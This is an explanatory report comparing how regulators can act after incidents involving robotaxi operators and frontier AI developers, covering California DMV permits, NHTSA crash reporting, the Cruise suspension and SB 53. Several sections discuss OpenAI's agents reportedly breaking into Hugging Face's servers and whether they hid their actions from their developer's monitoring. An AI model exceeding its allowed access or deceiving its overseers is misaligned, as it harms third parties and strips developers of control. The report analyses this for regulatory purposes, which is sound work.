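# What regulators can do after an incident: robotaxi operators and frontier AI developers compared

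## Who regulates robotaxis and who regulates frontier AI

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, from every freeway in the state (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Five days later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because its AI agents had broken into another AI company's servers in July, and asked a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The DMV could act without going to court because Waymo operates under DMV permits, whereas OpenAI needs no permit to develop its models.

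Post-incident leverage is what an authority can make a company do, or stop doing, after something has gone wrong. It depends heavily on the agencies, permits, reporting duties, investigators and legal powers that exist before the incident. Much of the enforcement system for cars is decades old. The federal road safety agency dates from 1970, and California has issued permits for self-driving tests since 2014. The system for advanced AI is far newer, and California's law on it took effect on 1 January 2026.

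A robotaxi operator carries passengers in cars controlled by an automated driving system, the hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions. Driver assistance can steer and brake, but a human must always supervise it. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a draft of the state's current rules, does not count a car as autonomous if it cannot drive without a human controlling or monitoring it. A company selling driver assistance therefore does not need the permits that Waymo needs.

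Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the companies that train them are frontier developers. Illinois's law applies to models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to Thompson Coburn's *Illinois’s New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Robotaxi rules, by contrast, apply to a car because of what it can do on a public road.

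### The robotaxi authorities

In California, the DMV decides whether driverless cars may use public roads. It issues permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one, and for deployment, which includes carrying passengers for a fee. Under rules finalized in April 2026, a company must go through these stages in order and complete 50,000 test miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

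The December 2025 draft listed five subjects for the safety case: functional safety, safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. Functional safety concerns what happens when a component fails. Safety of the intended function concerns situations in which every component works as designed but the car still does something dangerous. DMV staff review the safety case and may consult outside experts, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

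Each permit covers a defined set of places, road types, weather and other conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. The DMV can therefore remove one part of this set and leave the rest, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving. Other officials have smaller powers under the same rules. Police officers can issue a formal notice when a driverless car commits a moving violation, and local emergency officials can declare an area off limits. The operator then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave the area.

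A robotaxi operator that has the California DMV's permission to drive still needs the California Public Utilities Commission's permission to run a passenger service. In November 2025 the DMV expanded the area where Waymo could drive, but Waymo was still waiting for the Commission to approve its planned service in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

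At the national level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle defects and recalls. In a recall, the manufacturer must notify owners and the regulator of a safety defect and remedy it, often by a software update. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and do not need NHTSA's approval before sale. The agency investigates afterwards if it suspects a problem. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has also required named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance.

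A vehicle needs NHTSA's approval before it can go on the road only if it does not meet the federal standards, for instance because it has no steering wheel. It must then get an exemption. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes how the agency widened its exemption programme for research and demonstration vehicles in April 2025. Commercial robotaxis must still use a more demanding procedure. An ordinary production car with an automated driving system added may need no exemption, in which case NHTSA cannot keep it off the road by refusing one.

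The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot fine a company, suspend a permit or order a recall. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the Board published its findings on the cause and made recommendations to Uber, NHTSA and the state. The recipients could decide whether to follow them.

### The frontier AI authorities

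No US law requires a company to obtain a permit before it trains or releases a frontier model. In the absence of a federal approach, state legislatures have enacted some 150 laws on AI, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (July 2026). In May President Trump cancelled a plan that would have given the federal government power to vet frontier models, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois instead deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026).

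A developer writes and publishes a safety framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. No official has to approve the framework before the developer releases a model. Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to federal securities regulation, under which a company must disclose its risks and investors then judge for themselves. On that reading, Illinois has no authority to decide which models are acceptable. The comparison is a good one, but it leaves out the independent audits that Illinois also requires, the first state to do so according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

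California's frontier AI law (SB 53) requires developers to report critical safety incidents, as the law defines them, to the Office of Emergency Services, and it lets the attorney general sue for civil penalties. New York's law also requires incident reporting and creates a new oversight office. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it close to California's.

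When Bonta sued in November 2026, California's law was the only one of the three in force. KPMG gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date for New York's law, and Illinois's starts the same day. The Illinois law's duties on safety frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

State attorneys general also have older, broader powers that they can use against an AI company without waiting for an AI law. Benesch, another law firm, points to state statutes against unfair and deceptive practices, which an attorney general can use to challenge an AI system's misleading output. Bonta's suit also relies on laws that weren't written with AI in mind. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition statute and a section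 of its civil code on public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers the community. Boone noted that at least eight states had already sued OpenAI over its chatbot's effects on users.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices across most of the US economy, so it can investigate a frontier developer that makes false promises about safety. It does not license AI companies or review their models before release.

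The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. A developer must notify the Commission of its most powerful models but does not need approval to release them. The Commission can still require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the European market, and no US authority has an equivalent written power.

### Permission in advance and action afterwards

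A robotaxi operator in California may not deploy a car on a public road until the DMV approves its application. If the DMV later suspends the permit, the operator must stop, even if nobody has shown that it broke a law or injured anyone. In most trades, by contrast, a company may do whatever the law does not forbid, and an official who objects has to prove a breach.

A permit gives regulators leverage after an incident as well as before it. To obtain the permit, the company had to explain why its cars were safe, so after a crash officials can compare that explanation with what happened. Under the rules that the California DMV adopted in 2026, a misrepresentation about safety is by itself a ground for immediate suspension. The agency used an earlier version of that ground against the robotaxi operator Cruise, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Failure to answer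 a request for information is also a ground for suspension, whereas an attorney general whose subpoena goes unanswered has to ask a court to enforce it.

A permit suspension and a lawsuit also differ in whom delay hurts. An operator with a suspended permit loses revenue every day, so it has good reason to supply evidence and propose repairs quickly. A company defending a lawsuit can normally keep operating while the case proceeds, unless the judge grants an early injunction.

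Requiring a permit for AI would not automatically put a regulator in the DMV's position. The DMV's authority ends at the state border. It also depends on a clear definition of the activity that needs a permit, which is easier to write for driving on a public road than for developing software. The agents in the July attack ran on experimental models inside OpenAI's research environment, according to the California Attorney General's Office, so a permit requirement that covered only the release of finished models would not have applied to them. California avoids this gap with cars by requiring permits for both testing and deployment.

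A regulator can also have strong powers to act after an incident without having issued a permit. NHTSA can order a recall of a car it never approved, and the European Commission can require the withdrawal of a model it never licensed. In both cases the legislature wrote the power directly into law. The table lists the power to issue permits separately from the power to act afterwards, since an authority may have one without the other.

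| Authority | What it controls | Permission needed in advance? | Can it intervene without a court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Testing and deployment of driverless cars | Yes | Yes, by suspending or restricting a permit |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Carrying passengers | Yes | Yes, through its own permits |
| NHTSA | Vehicle defects and recalls | No, except for vehicles outside federal standards | It can order a recall, but may need a court to enforce the order |
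| National Transportation Safety Board | Accident investigation | No | No, it only recommends |
| State attorneys general | Breaches of state law, including the frontier AI laws | No | No, they must sue or reach a settlement |
| State AI reporting offices | Incident reports and developers' disclosures | No | No power to halt a model |
| FTC | Unfair and deceptive practices | No | Only through a settlement or its own hearing process |
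| European Commission's AI Office | General-purpose models in the EU | No, though developers must notify it of the most powerful | Yes, the Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall |

### Four questions about any power

It is hard to judge how strong these powers are from their names. A "recall" may be a software update that passengers never notice, while a "restriction" may close a company's most profitable routes. It is fairer to compare the powers by what triggers them, how quickly they take effect, who carries the burden of proof, and what activity they stop.

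The trigger is the event or finding that entitles an authority to act. Some powers require a breach of the law, while others require only an official judgment about danger, such as the DMV's finding that Waymo's freeway driving was an "imminent hazard". Officials can use a power based on danger earlier because they don't have to prove fault first, but it also leaves more to their discretion.

How quickly a regulator acts depends on its legal procedures and on how long it takes to start them. The DMV's rules provide for 30 days' written notice before an ordinary suspension and for immediate suspension in listed cases. Much of the delay may come before any procedure begins. OpenAI disclosed the July attack on 21 July, and Bonta filed his suit almost four months later, on 16 November, but the filing did not itself oblige the company to change anything.

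The side with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is unclear. In a lawsuit, the state must persuade the court before it obtains a final order. After an immediate suspension by the DMV, the company may request a hearing, but it must show there why the suspension should not continue, and the request does not pause the suspension. This matters a great deal with a new technology, because nobody may yet know exactly why the software failed. In the meantime, the DMV's procedure keeps the cars off the road, while a defendant in a lawsuit usually keeps operating.

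The last question is how much of a company's activity each action stops. Waymo lost access to freeways in November but continued to carry passengers on surface streets, where the company counts more than half a million trips a week. A recall may leave every car in service once the new software is installed. A civil penalty doesn't directly stop any activity, and a developer that pays one can keep training the same model unless a court also orders it to change its practices.

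## Incident reports: what companies must tell regulators, and when

A regulator can use its powers only after it learns that something has gone wrong. Robotaxi operators must report crashes to NHTSA, and California requires further reports from its permit holders. Frontier developers in the United States had no comparable duty until SB 53. Neither system covers everything a regulator might want to know. Waymo's drive into a closed freeway work zone and the July attack by OpenAI's agents are both either borderline cases or outside what the law requires a company to report.

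### The federal order on crash reports

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order under 49 U.S.C. 30166, a section of federal vehicle safety law that lets the agency order "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), was issued in April 2025, took effect on 16 June and runs for three years from the date of issue. It is meant to help the agency find safety defects in driving software that call for a recall. It binds only the companies that NHTSA has named and served with a copy. There were 106 of these in 2026, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, including chip makers such as NVIDIA and Qualcomm as well as carmakers and robotaxi developers.

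The duty covers only crashes, defined as physical impacts with another road user or with property that cause, or allegedly cause, damage, injury or death. A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything. If a robotaxi brakes suddenly and a van swerves around it into a lamp post, the robotaxi counts as involved as soon as someone alleges that its braking contributed.

The driving software must also have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. A failed attempt to switch it on also counts as engagement. Without this time window, a company could leave out crashes in which the software switched off at the last moment. In October 2021, for example, a test car from the robotaxi developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a sign in California within 2.5 seconds of its automated driving system shutting down, according to the California Assembly's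 *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing.

The deadline depends on how serious the crash is. A company has five calendar days to report if someone dies or goes to hospital, if an air bag deploys, or if any vehicle in the crash hits a pedestrian, a cyclist or another person outside a car. The five-day deadline also applies when a vehicle needs towing, for automated driving systems but not for driver assistance.

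Companies must report less serious crashes involving automated driving by the 15th of the following month if the property damage will probably exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they must report a crash only if the automated car was the sole vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or an object. An operator therefore does not have to report a crash in which a human driver bumps a waiting robotaxi from behind and scratches its paint. Companies do not have to file monthly reports for driver assistance crashes. NHTSA holds automated driving to the stricter standard because the software has more control over the car.

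The reporting period starts when the company receives notice of the crash. Notice can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and the company may not delay its report to verify the facts. If it later learns something materially new about a serious crash, such as a worse injury, it must file an update the following month.

### How the order has changed

NHTSA served the original order on 108 companies on 29 June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order gave companies one day to report a serious crash. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), issued that August, replaced a PDF form with a web portal but did not change the criteria. Later that year, NHTSA (2021) decided to give companies five days to report crashes involving only a tow-away or an air bag. According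 to Walters and Watkins's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (2023), that change took effect on 15 May 2023, in a version of the order that also revised the definition of "engaged".

The 2025 version relaxed the duty further:

- All serious crashes moved to the five-day deadline, including deaths.
- The $1,000 threshold replaced a rule that companies report every crash involving automated driving, however slight.
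- Tow-aways no longer counted for driver assistance.
- Companies with nothing to report no longer had to file a monthly report confirming it.
- One company could report a crash on behalf of others that shared responsibility for the vehicle.

NHTSA said it dropped the one-day deadline because its staff often did not follow up on a report for several days, and because most companies contacted the agency directly after a noteworthy crash. The second reason is weaker, because a company with something to hide is the least likely to do so.

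The order came up for renewal in 2026. Federal agencies need approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget to keep collecting information in this way, so NHTSA published its plans on 4 March and invited comments. It received 14, most of which supported continuing the collection for three more years.

Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, supported renewal but wanted a stronger order. It objected that companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the written account of how a crash happened. It also argued that requiring companies to report only the crashes they learn about favours those that do not collect crash data from their cars. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving BlueCruise, its driver assistance system, from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of another, in Philadelphia, when federal investigators contacted it a month after the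 crash. Consumer Reports proposed requiring any company that can monitor its vehicles to find and report incidents.

This weakness matters less for robotaxis, because their operators watch the fleet continuously. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, also notes that automated driving systems tend to have advanced recording equipment. By contrast, a carmaker may not learn of a crash in a privately owned car unless the owner reports it.

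The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, opposed the order in its current form. It asked NHTSA to drop driver assistance from the order, exclude minor damage and count the five-day reporting deadline in business days instead of calendar days. It also wanted to cut the engagement window from 30 seconds to five, in line with a United Nations regulation. The Pony.ai crash would still have fallen inside the shorter window. The Alliance also argued that such a broad duty should go through formal rulemaking, in which an agency must publish a proposal and answer objections. This argument has some force, because driver assistance that combines steering with speed control was available in about half of new vehicles by model year 2025.

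The Alliance also pointed out that the data do not allow fair comparisons, because NHTSA does not adjust crash counts for the number of vehicles or the miles they drive. That is true, but the obvious remedy is to collect the mileage. The Alliance would instead support a national database for automated vehicles, provided states could no longer require their own reports. NHTSA left the order unchanged and asked for the three-year extension.

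### What California adds

California requires permit holders to send the DMV the same crash reports they send NHTSA, on the same timetable. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7*, the state's rules for test vehicles, that duty continues even if NHTSA rescinds the federal order. The Alliance's ban on state reporting would prevent California from continuing to receive the reports in that case. The state's earlier rules required crash reports only for test vehicles, but the DMV received reports of crashes involving deployed robotaxis anyway, according to the California Assembly.

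The 2026 rules also cover events without a collision. Until then, the DMV had learned about cars stalled in traffic only from social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. Under the federal order, these stops counted as crashes only if there was a collision.

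Operators must now file monthly reports with the DMV on four subjects:

- Immobilizations: a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely.
- System failures: the automated driving system malfunctions and a test driver has to take over.
- Mileage: the distance that the cars cover in autonomous mode.
- Hard braking, for test vehicles only: the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or longer, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

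These duties began 120 days after the rules took effect, so none applied before late August 2026. Even under these duties, many of the stops during the San Francisco power cut might not count as immobilizations, because Waymo's cars eventually finished their trips and returned to their depot.

The reports on system failures replace the state's older "disengagement" reports, which covered every occasion when the autonomous mode switched off, many of them routine or precautionary. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the new category is meant to identify the failures that matter for safety. The DMV will therefore receive fewer entries, and it must rely on the company to decide which takeovers followed a malfunction.

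Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue notices for traffic violations. The company must pass each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the car put people at risk. The DMV can then ask for video and sensor data. It can also ask for the sensor record of a collision. Test cars must store at least the last 30 seconds before impact, and the company must keep that record for three years. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8*, which covers deployed vehicles, a company that reports a safety defect to NHTSA must send the DMV a copy the same day.

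### A Waymo car in a closed work zone

Suppose a Waymo car drives into a freeway work zone that is closed to traffic, as several did before the DMV's November restriction, and leaves without hitting anything. The federal order does not require Waymo to report this, even if a worker had to jump out of the way, because there was no physical impact.

Small changes to the facts would change whether and when Waymo must report. If the car ran over and damaged a traffic cone, Waymo would have to include the crash in its monthly report, however cheap the cone, because the car struck an object. If a truck swerved to avoid the car and hit a barrier, Waymo might have to report that too. If the car struck and injured a worker, Waymo would have five days to report it.

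NHTSA can still act on an event that nobody had to report. The order expressly leaves it free to consider incidents without a crash and to open a defect investigation, but it has to hear about them some other way. The DMV is more likely to hear about such an event. Driving into a closed road is very likely a traffic violation, so an officer at the scene could issue a notice and mark it for priority review. Without an officer there, the DMV could rely on a credible report from the public or another agency to send the company a "preliminary information notice", a request for details of the incident. It can shorten the time for an answer if it suspects an imminent hazard. The new monthly reports would help less, because a car that drives out by itself is not immobilized, and a car that gets stuck in a closed lane may not be in an "active" one.

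### SB 53's definition, applied to the July attack

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must instead alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the text of the law published by the legal database Counsel Stack, the report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. The reporting section gives the Office no power to demand logs or other technical records, whereas the DMV can ask for a car's sensor data.

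The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill from the month it passed, lists four descriptions, and an event qualifies if it fits any of them. The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, can serve as a test case. It caused no reported injury.

One description covers accessing, changing or stealing a frontier model's weights without authorization, but only if this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. The attack caused no death or injury, so it does not qualify on this ground, whatever the agents reached on Hugging Face's servers.

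Loss of control of a frontier model must also be reported, but again only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI arguably lost control of agents that broke into another company, but without an injury, the law does not require a report on that ground.

A developer must also report harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" materializes. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A break-in by unsupervised agents fits the second category, but it doesn't meet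 the thresholds unless the damage turns out to exceed $1 billion, and a fall in a company's share price does not count towards that figure. The state could argue that any harm from such a risk is enough, since this part of the definition refers only to "harm", but the thresholds would then have little effect.

The remaining description requires no injury or damage. It applies when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deceiving Hugging Face would not be enough. The attack could qualify if the agents hid what they were doing from OpenAI's monitoring, but probably not if they just found an unguarded route to the internet.

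The incident could fit this description even though the agents were taking part in a test, because the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and this one tested hacking skill. The models were unreleased, but the law would still cover them if they met its threshold for computing power. On catastrophic risk, a successful break-in by agents acting alone is reasonable evidence that a more damaging one is possible. Whether the incident fits the description therefore depends mainly on what the agents did to OpenAI's own safeguards.

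The gap is partly deliberate. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to opposition by narrowing some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. This removed some near misses from the reporting duty, although near misses are often the least harmful way to learn about a danger.

OpenAI's public disclosure of the attack does not count as a report to the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot find out whether the company filed one by requesting a copy. The Office and the attorney general may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the Office must also produce an annual summary of anonymized and combined information for the governor and the legislature.

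### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's deadline is much shorter. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) will give a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's new oversight office, part of the Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or, if earlier, when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot extend the deadline by prolonging its own inquiry. If death or serious injury is imminent, the limit is 24 hours, as in California.

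But the definition is no broader. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which produced the final text, contains the same four descriptions as SB 53, so an attack like the one in July would raise the same doubts there. New York also keeps the reports confidential, and its annual summaries start in 2028, though the office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can sue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither that law nor Illinois's, which also requires incident reporting, takes effect until January 2027.

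Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most powerful ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act sets no number of days, but a voluntary code of practice gives its signatories two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day category does not require an injury, so it fits an event like the July attack better than most of SB 53's definition does. It may not cover experimental models, though, because the Act's duties generally apply to models that a company has placed on the European market.

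### What the reports let a regulator see

The systems differ most in how they treat rates, near misses and a company's own testing.

| | Federal crash order | California DMV | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | Yes, by company | Yes, by company | Yes, but the annual summary names no one |
| Rates | No, companies need not report mileage | Yes, using monthly mileage | No, developers report no measure of use |
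| Near misses | No | Some, through hard braking, stalled cars and police notices | Only a model's deception of its developer |
| The company's own testing | On public roads only | On public roads only | Yes, including internal use of unreleased models |

Companies reported 927 crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA in the 12 months before June 2026, according to the California Assembly. Since reporting began in 2021, they have reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. Over the same period, they reported 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. NHTSA expects far more, and based its renewal request on about 5,425 crash reports a year for automated driving, nearly six times the recent figure.

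Such counts alone show very little about safety. A company with many crashes may just have driven more miles than others, and NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. The DMV can now calculate each company's crashes per mile in California. Frontier AI has no equivalent measure. A state office could ask how many hours a developer's agents had run or how many tasks they had attempted, but SB 53 does not require developers to report either. The first annual summary will therefore give Californians a count of incidents but not a rate.

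Outsiders can also check the federal data. NHTSA publishes a new file each month that identifies the company, the vehicle model and the circumstances of each crash. Companies can ask the agency to withhold the software version, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the crash narrative. Consumer Reports objected because these are among the most useful items for working out what went wrong. Anyone can still see which company had a crash, whereas only officials will know which frontier AI developer had an incident.

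The federal order covers prototype cars but doesn't require companies to report crashes on private test tracks. SB 53 makes no such exception for private testing. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, normally every three months. This makes sense for software that can cause harm outside the company while it is still being tested. But the developer writes the summaries and initially decides whether an event meets the definition of a reportable incident. Robotaxi operators also report on themselves, but a crash on a public road usually leaves a damaged car, a witness or an insurance claim, so NHTSA has some chance of noticing a missing report. If a model deceives its developer during internal testing, the only evidence may be in the developer's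 own records.

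## Suspending or narrowing a permit in California: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026

Once the California DMV knows about a dangerous event, it can act on the operator's permit, as it has with two robotaxi operators. In October 2023 it suspended Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary, after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. By the DMV's account, the company did not mention the dragging when it described the crash. In November 2026 the agency barred Waymo from freeways over incidents in which nobody was hurt. In 2023 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a whole permit, but it had since rewritten its rules so that it could also take away part of one.

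### The rules in force in 2023

Title 13 of the California Code of Regulations contains the state's motor vehicle rules. In 2023, section 227.42 governed the suspension of test permits, and section 228.20 governed the suspension of deployment permits. The California DMV has since renumbered both sections. In its *Order to Adopt*, section 227.42 covers applications for driverless test permits.

Under the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit*, the DMV normally had to give a company 15 days' written notice before suspending its test permit, but had to suspend it immediately if the company's conduct endangered people on a public road. Grounds for suspension included any "act or omission" by the company, its employees or its contractors that the DMV believed made the testing an unreasonable risk to the public. An omission could include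 keeping quiet in a meeting.

For a deployment permit the ordinary notice was 30 days. The California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* also allowed immediate suspension, at the DMV's discretion, in six situations. Four of them turned on the company's paperwork or on federal action:

- The company had lost its licence as a vehicle manufacturer.
- Its cars had automated functions that it had not disclosed in its application.
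- NHTSA had found that the technology disabled safety equipment required by federal law.
- The technology was under an open federal recall, in which case the DMV could ground only the recalled cars.

The DMV could also act immediately if the company had misrepresented any information related to the safety of its technology, or if the DMV concluded from the cars' performance that they were not safe for the public. The misrepresentation ground did not mention intent, so the DMV did not have to prove that anyone had meant to deceive it.

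A suspended company had to keep the affected cars off the road until the DMV verified that the company had corrected the deficiencies. The DMV had to state its reasons at the start, but the burden of proof then fell on the company, and the rules set no deadline for the DMV to decide. The company could demand a hearing, and for a test permit the California Code of Regulations' *Demand for Hearing* gave it 60 days to do so. The hearing took place before the DMV's director or a representative, so the agency reviewed its own decision.

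These powers were strong but blunt, which had already caused the DMV difficulty that summer. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission approved round-the-clock commercial service by Cruise. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV had no power to order a cut in the fleet. According to the California Assembly, it did not want to take the whole service off the road, so it worked out a voluntary 50 per cent cut with Cruise.

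### The crash of 2 October 2023 and the disputed video

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian in a crosswalk near Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and left the scene. The pedestrian fell into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked hard and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over while she was underneath it. It moved about 20 feet and reached 7 miles per hour before stopping again with her still under the car, according to the California DMV's suspension order (2023).

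The DMV was concerned about what Cruise's software did after the car first stopped. It did not blame Cruise for the first impact, which a human driver caused. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after most minor collisions, but it can be deadly if the system has not detected a person under the car.

On 3 October, officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol met Cruise's representatives. According to the order, the video that officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October, it suspended Cruise's deployment permit and its driverless test permit. Cruise learned of the decision at 10:30 that morning, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED.

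Cruise disputed the DMV's account and said it had shown officials the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to review the affair, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the whole video at meetings with several agencies, but that poor internet connections had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The firm found no evidence that the company had intended to deceive anyone. It also found that nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging aloud, and it faulted the company's leaders for an adversarial attitude toward regulators.

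If Quinn Emanuel was right, Cruise could honestly believe that it had played the video, and the DMV could honestly believe that it had not seen the end of it. That would matter in a fraud trial, but it mattered much less here because the DMV also complained about what Cruise did not say. Cruise's staff knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian but did not mention it in a meeting about the crash.

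### Unsafe cars or a misleading account?

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It also suspended the driverless test permit. It said the cars' behaviour required immediate action to protect people on the road, and that the company's failure to disclose the dragging had itself made the testing an unreasonable risk.

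The California DMV needed a separate argument for suspending the test permit, because the car in the crash was operating under the deployment permit. It reasoned that the test cars might also be unable to respond "in a safe and appropriate manner" when a pedestrian was involved. The DMV did not claim to have found the fault in the test cars. It treated its uncertainty as a reason to stop them, writing that their continued operation was an unreasonable risk until it could settle the question.

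The timing doesn't show whether the dragging or the gap in Cruise's account mattered more to the DMV's decision. The DMV learned of both at once, when another agency told it that the car had moved again.

The scope of the suspension suggests that the California DMV's main concern was safety. The DMV left in place Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver, who can stop a car from pulling over on top of someone. A safety driver does not resolve doubts about the managers' candor, so if distrust of the company had been the main reason, the DMV would have had grounds to suspend all three permits.

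Later events suggest that the misrepresentation mattered more than the software fault. Cruise recalled its software that November to fix how its cars behaved after a collision, but according to the California Assembly, it never regained permission to operate without a human driver. A company can fix software much faster than it can regain a regulator's trust in its test results. The DMV's restraint in August also suggests that it would tolerate a good deal of bad driving from a company that cooperated.

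The dragging alone probably justified taking the driverless cars off the road for a time. If Cruise had described it on 3 October, the DMV might still have suspended the permits, but the company would have had a far better chance of returning quickly. The DMV did not treat the dragging and the omission as fully separate reasons. It wrote that the omission hindered its ability to evaluate the cars in time and so put the public at risk.

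### Two million dollars in fines and a lost business

The Public Utilities Commission suspended Cruise's permission to carry members of the public, whether or not they paid, within about a day of the DMV's action. On 26 October Cruise stopped its driverless operations nationwide, although California's orders did not apply in Phoenix, Houston or Austin. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and in December the company laid off about 900 people, roughly a quarter of its staff.

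The financial penalties came much later. The Commission approved its settlement with Cruise more than eight months after the crash, and the federal authorities took about a year.

| Authority | Date | Reason | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | Withholding information about the crash | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | Incomplete reports under the Standing General Order | $1,500,000 |
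| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | A false report in a federal investigation | $500,000 |
| Total | | | $2,112,500 |

All three penalties were for what Cruise told the authorities, not for dragging the pedestrian. NHTSA's was a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts duties as well as a fine. Cruise's first crash reports to the agency had left out the dragging, and the order required the company to submit a plan for better reporting and to give NHTSA extra information about its operations for at least two years. The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, in which Cruise admitted to submitting a false report and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if the company complied with the agreement for three years.

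Cruise also reached a private settlement with the pedestrian, which press reports put at between $8 million and $12 million. If those reports are right, the settlement cost Cruise at least three times as much as all the public penalties combined.

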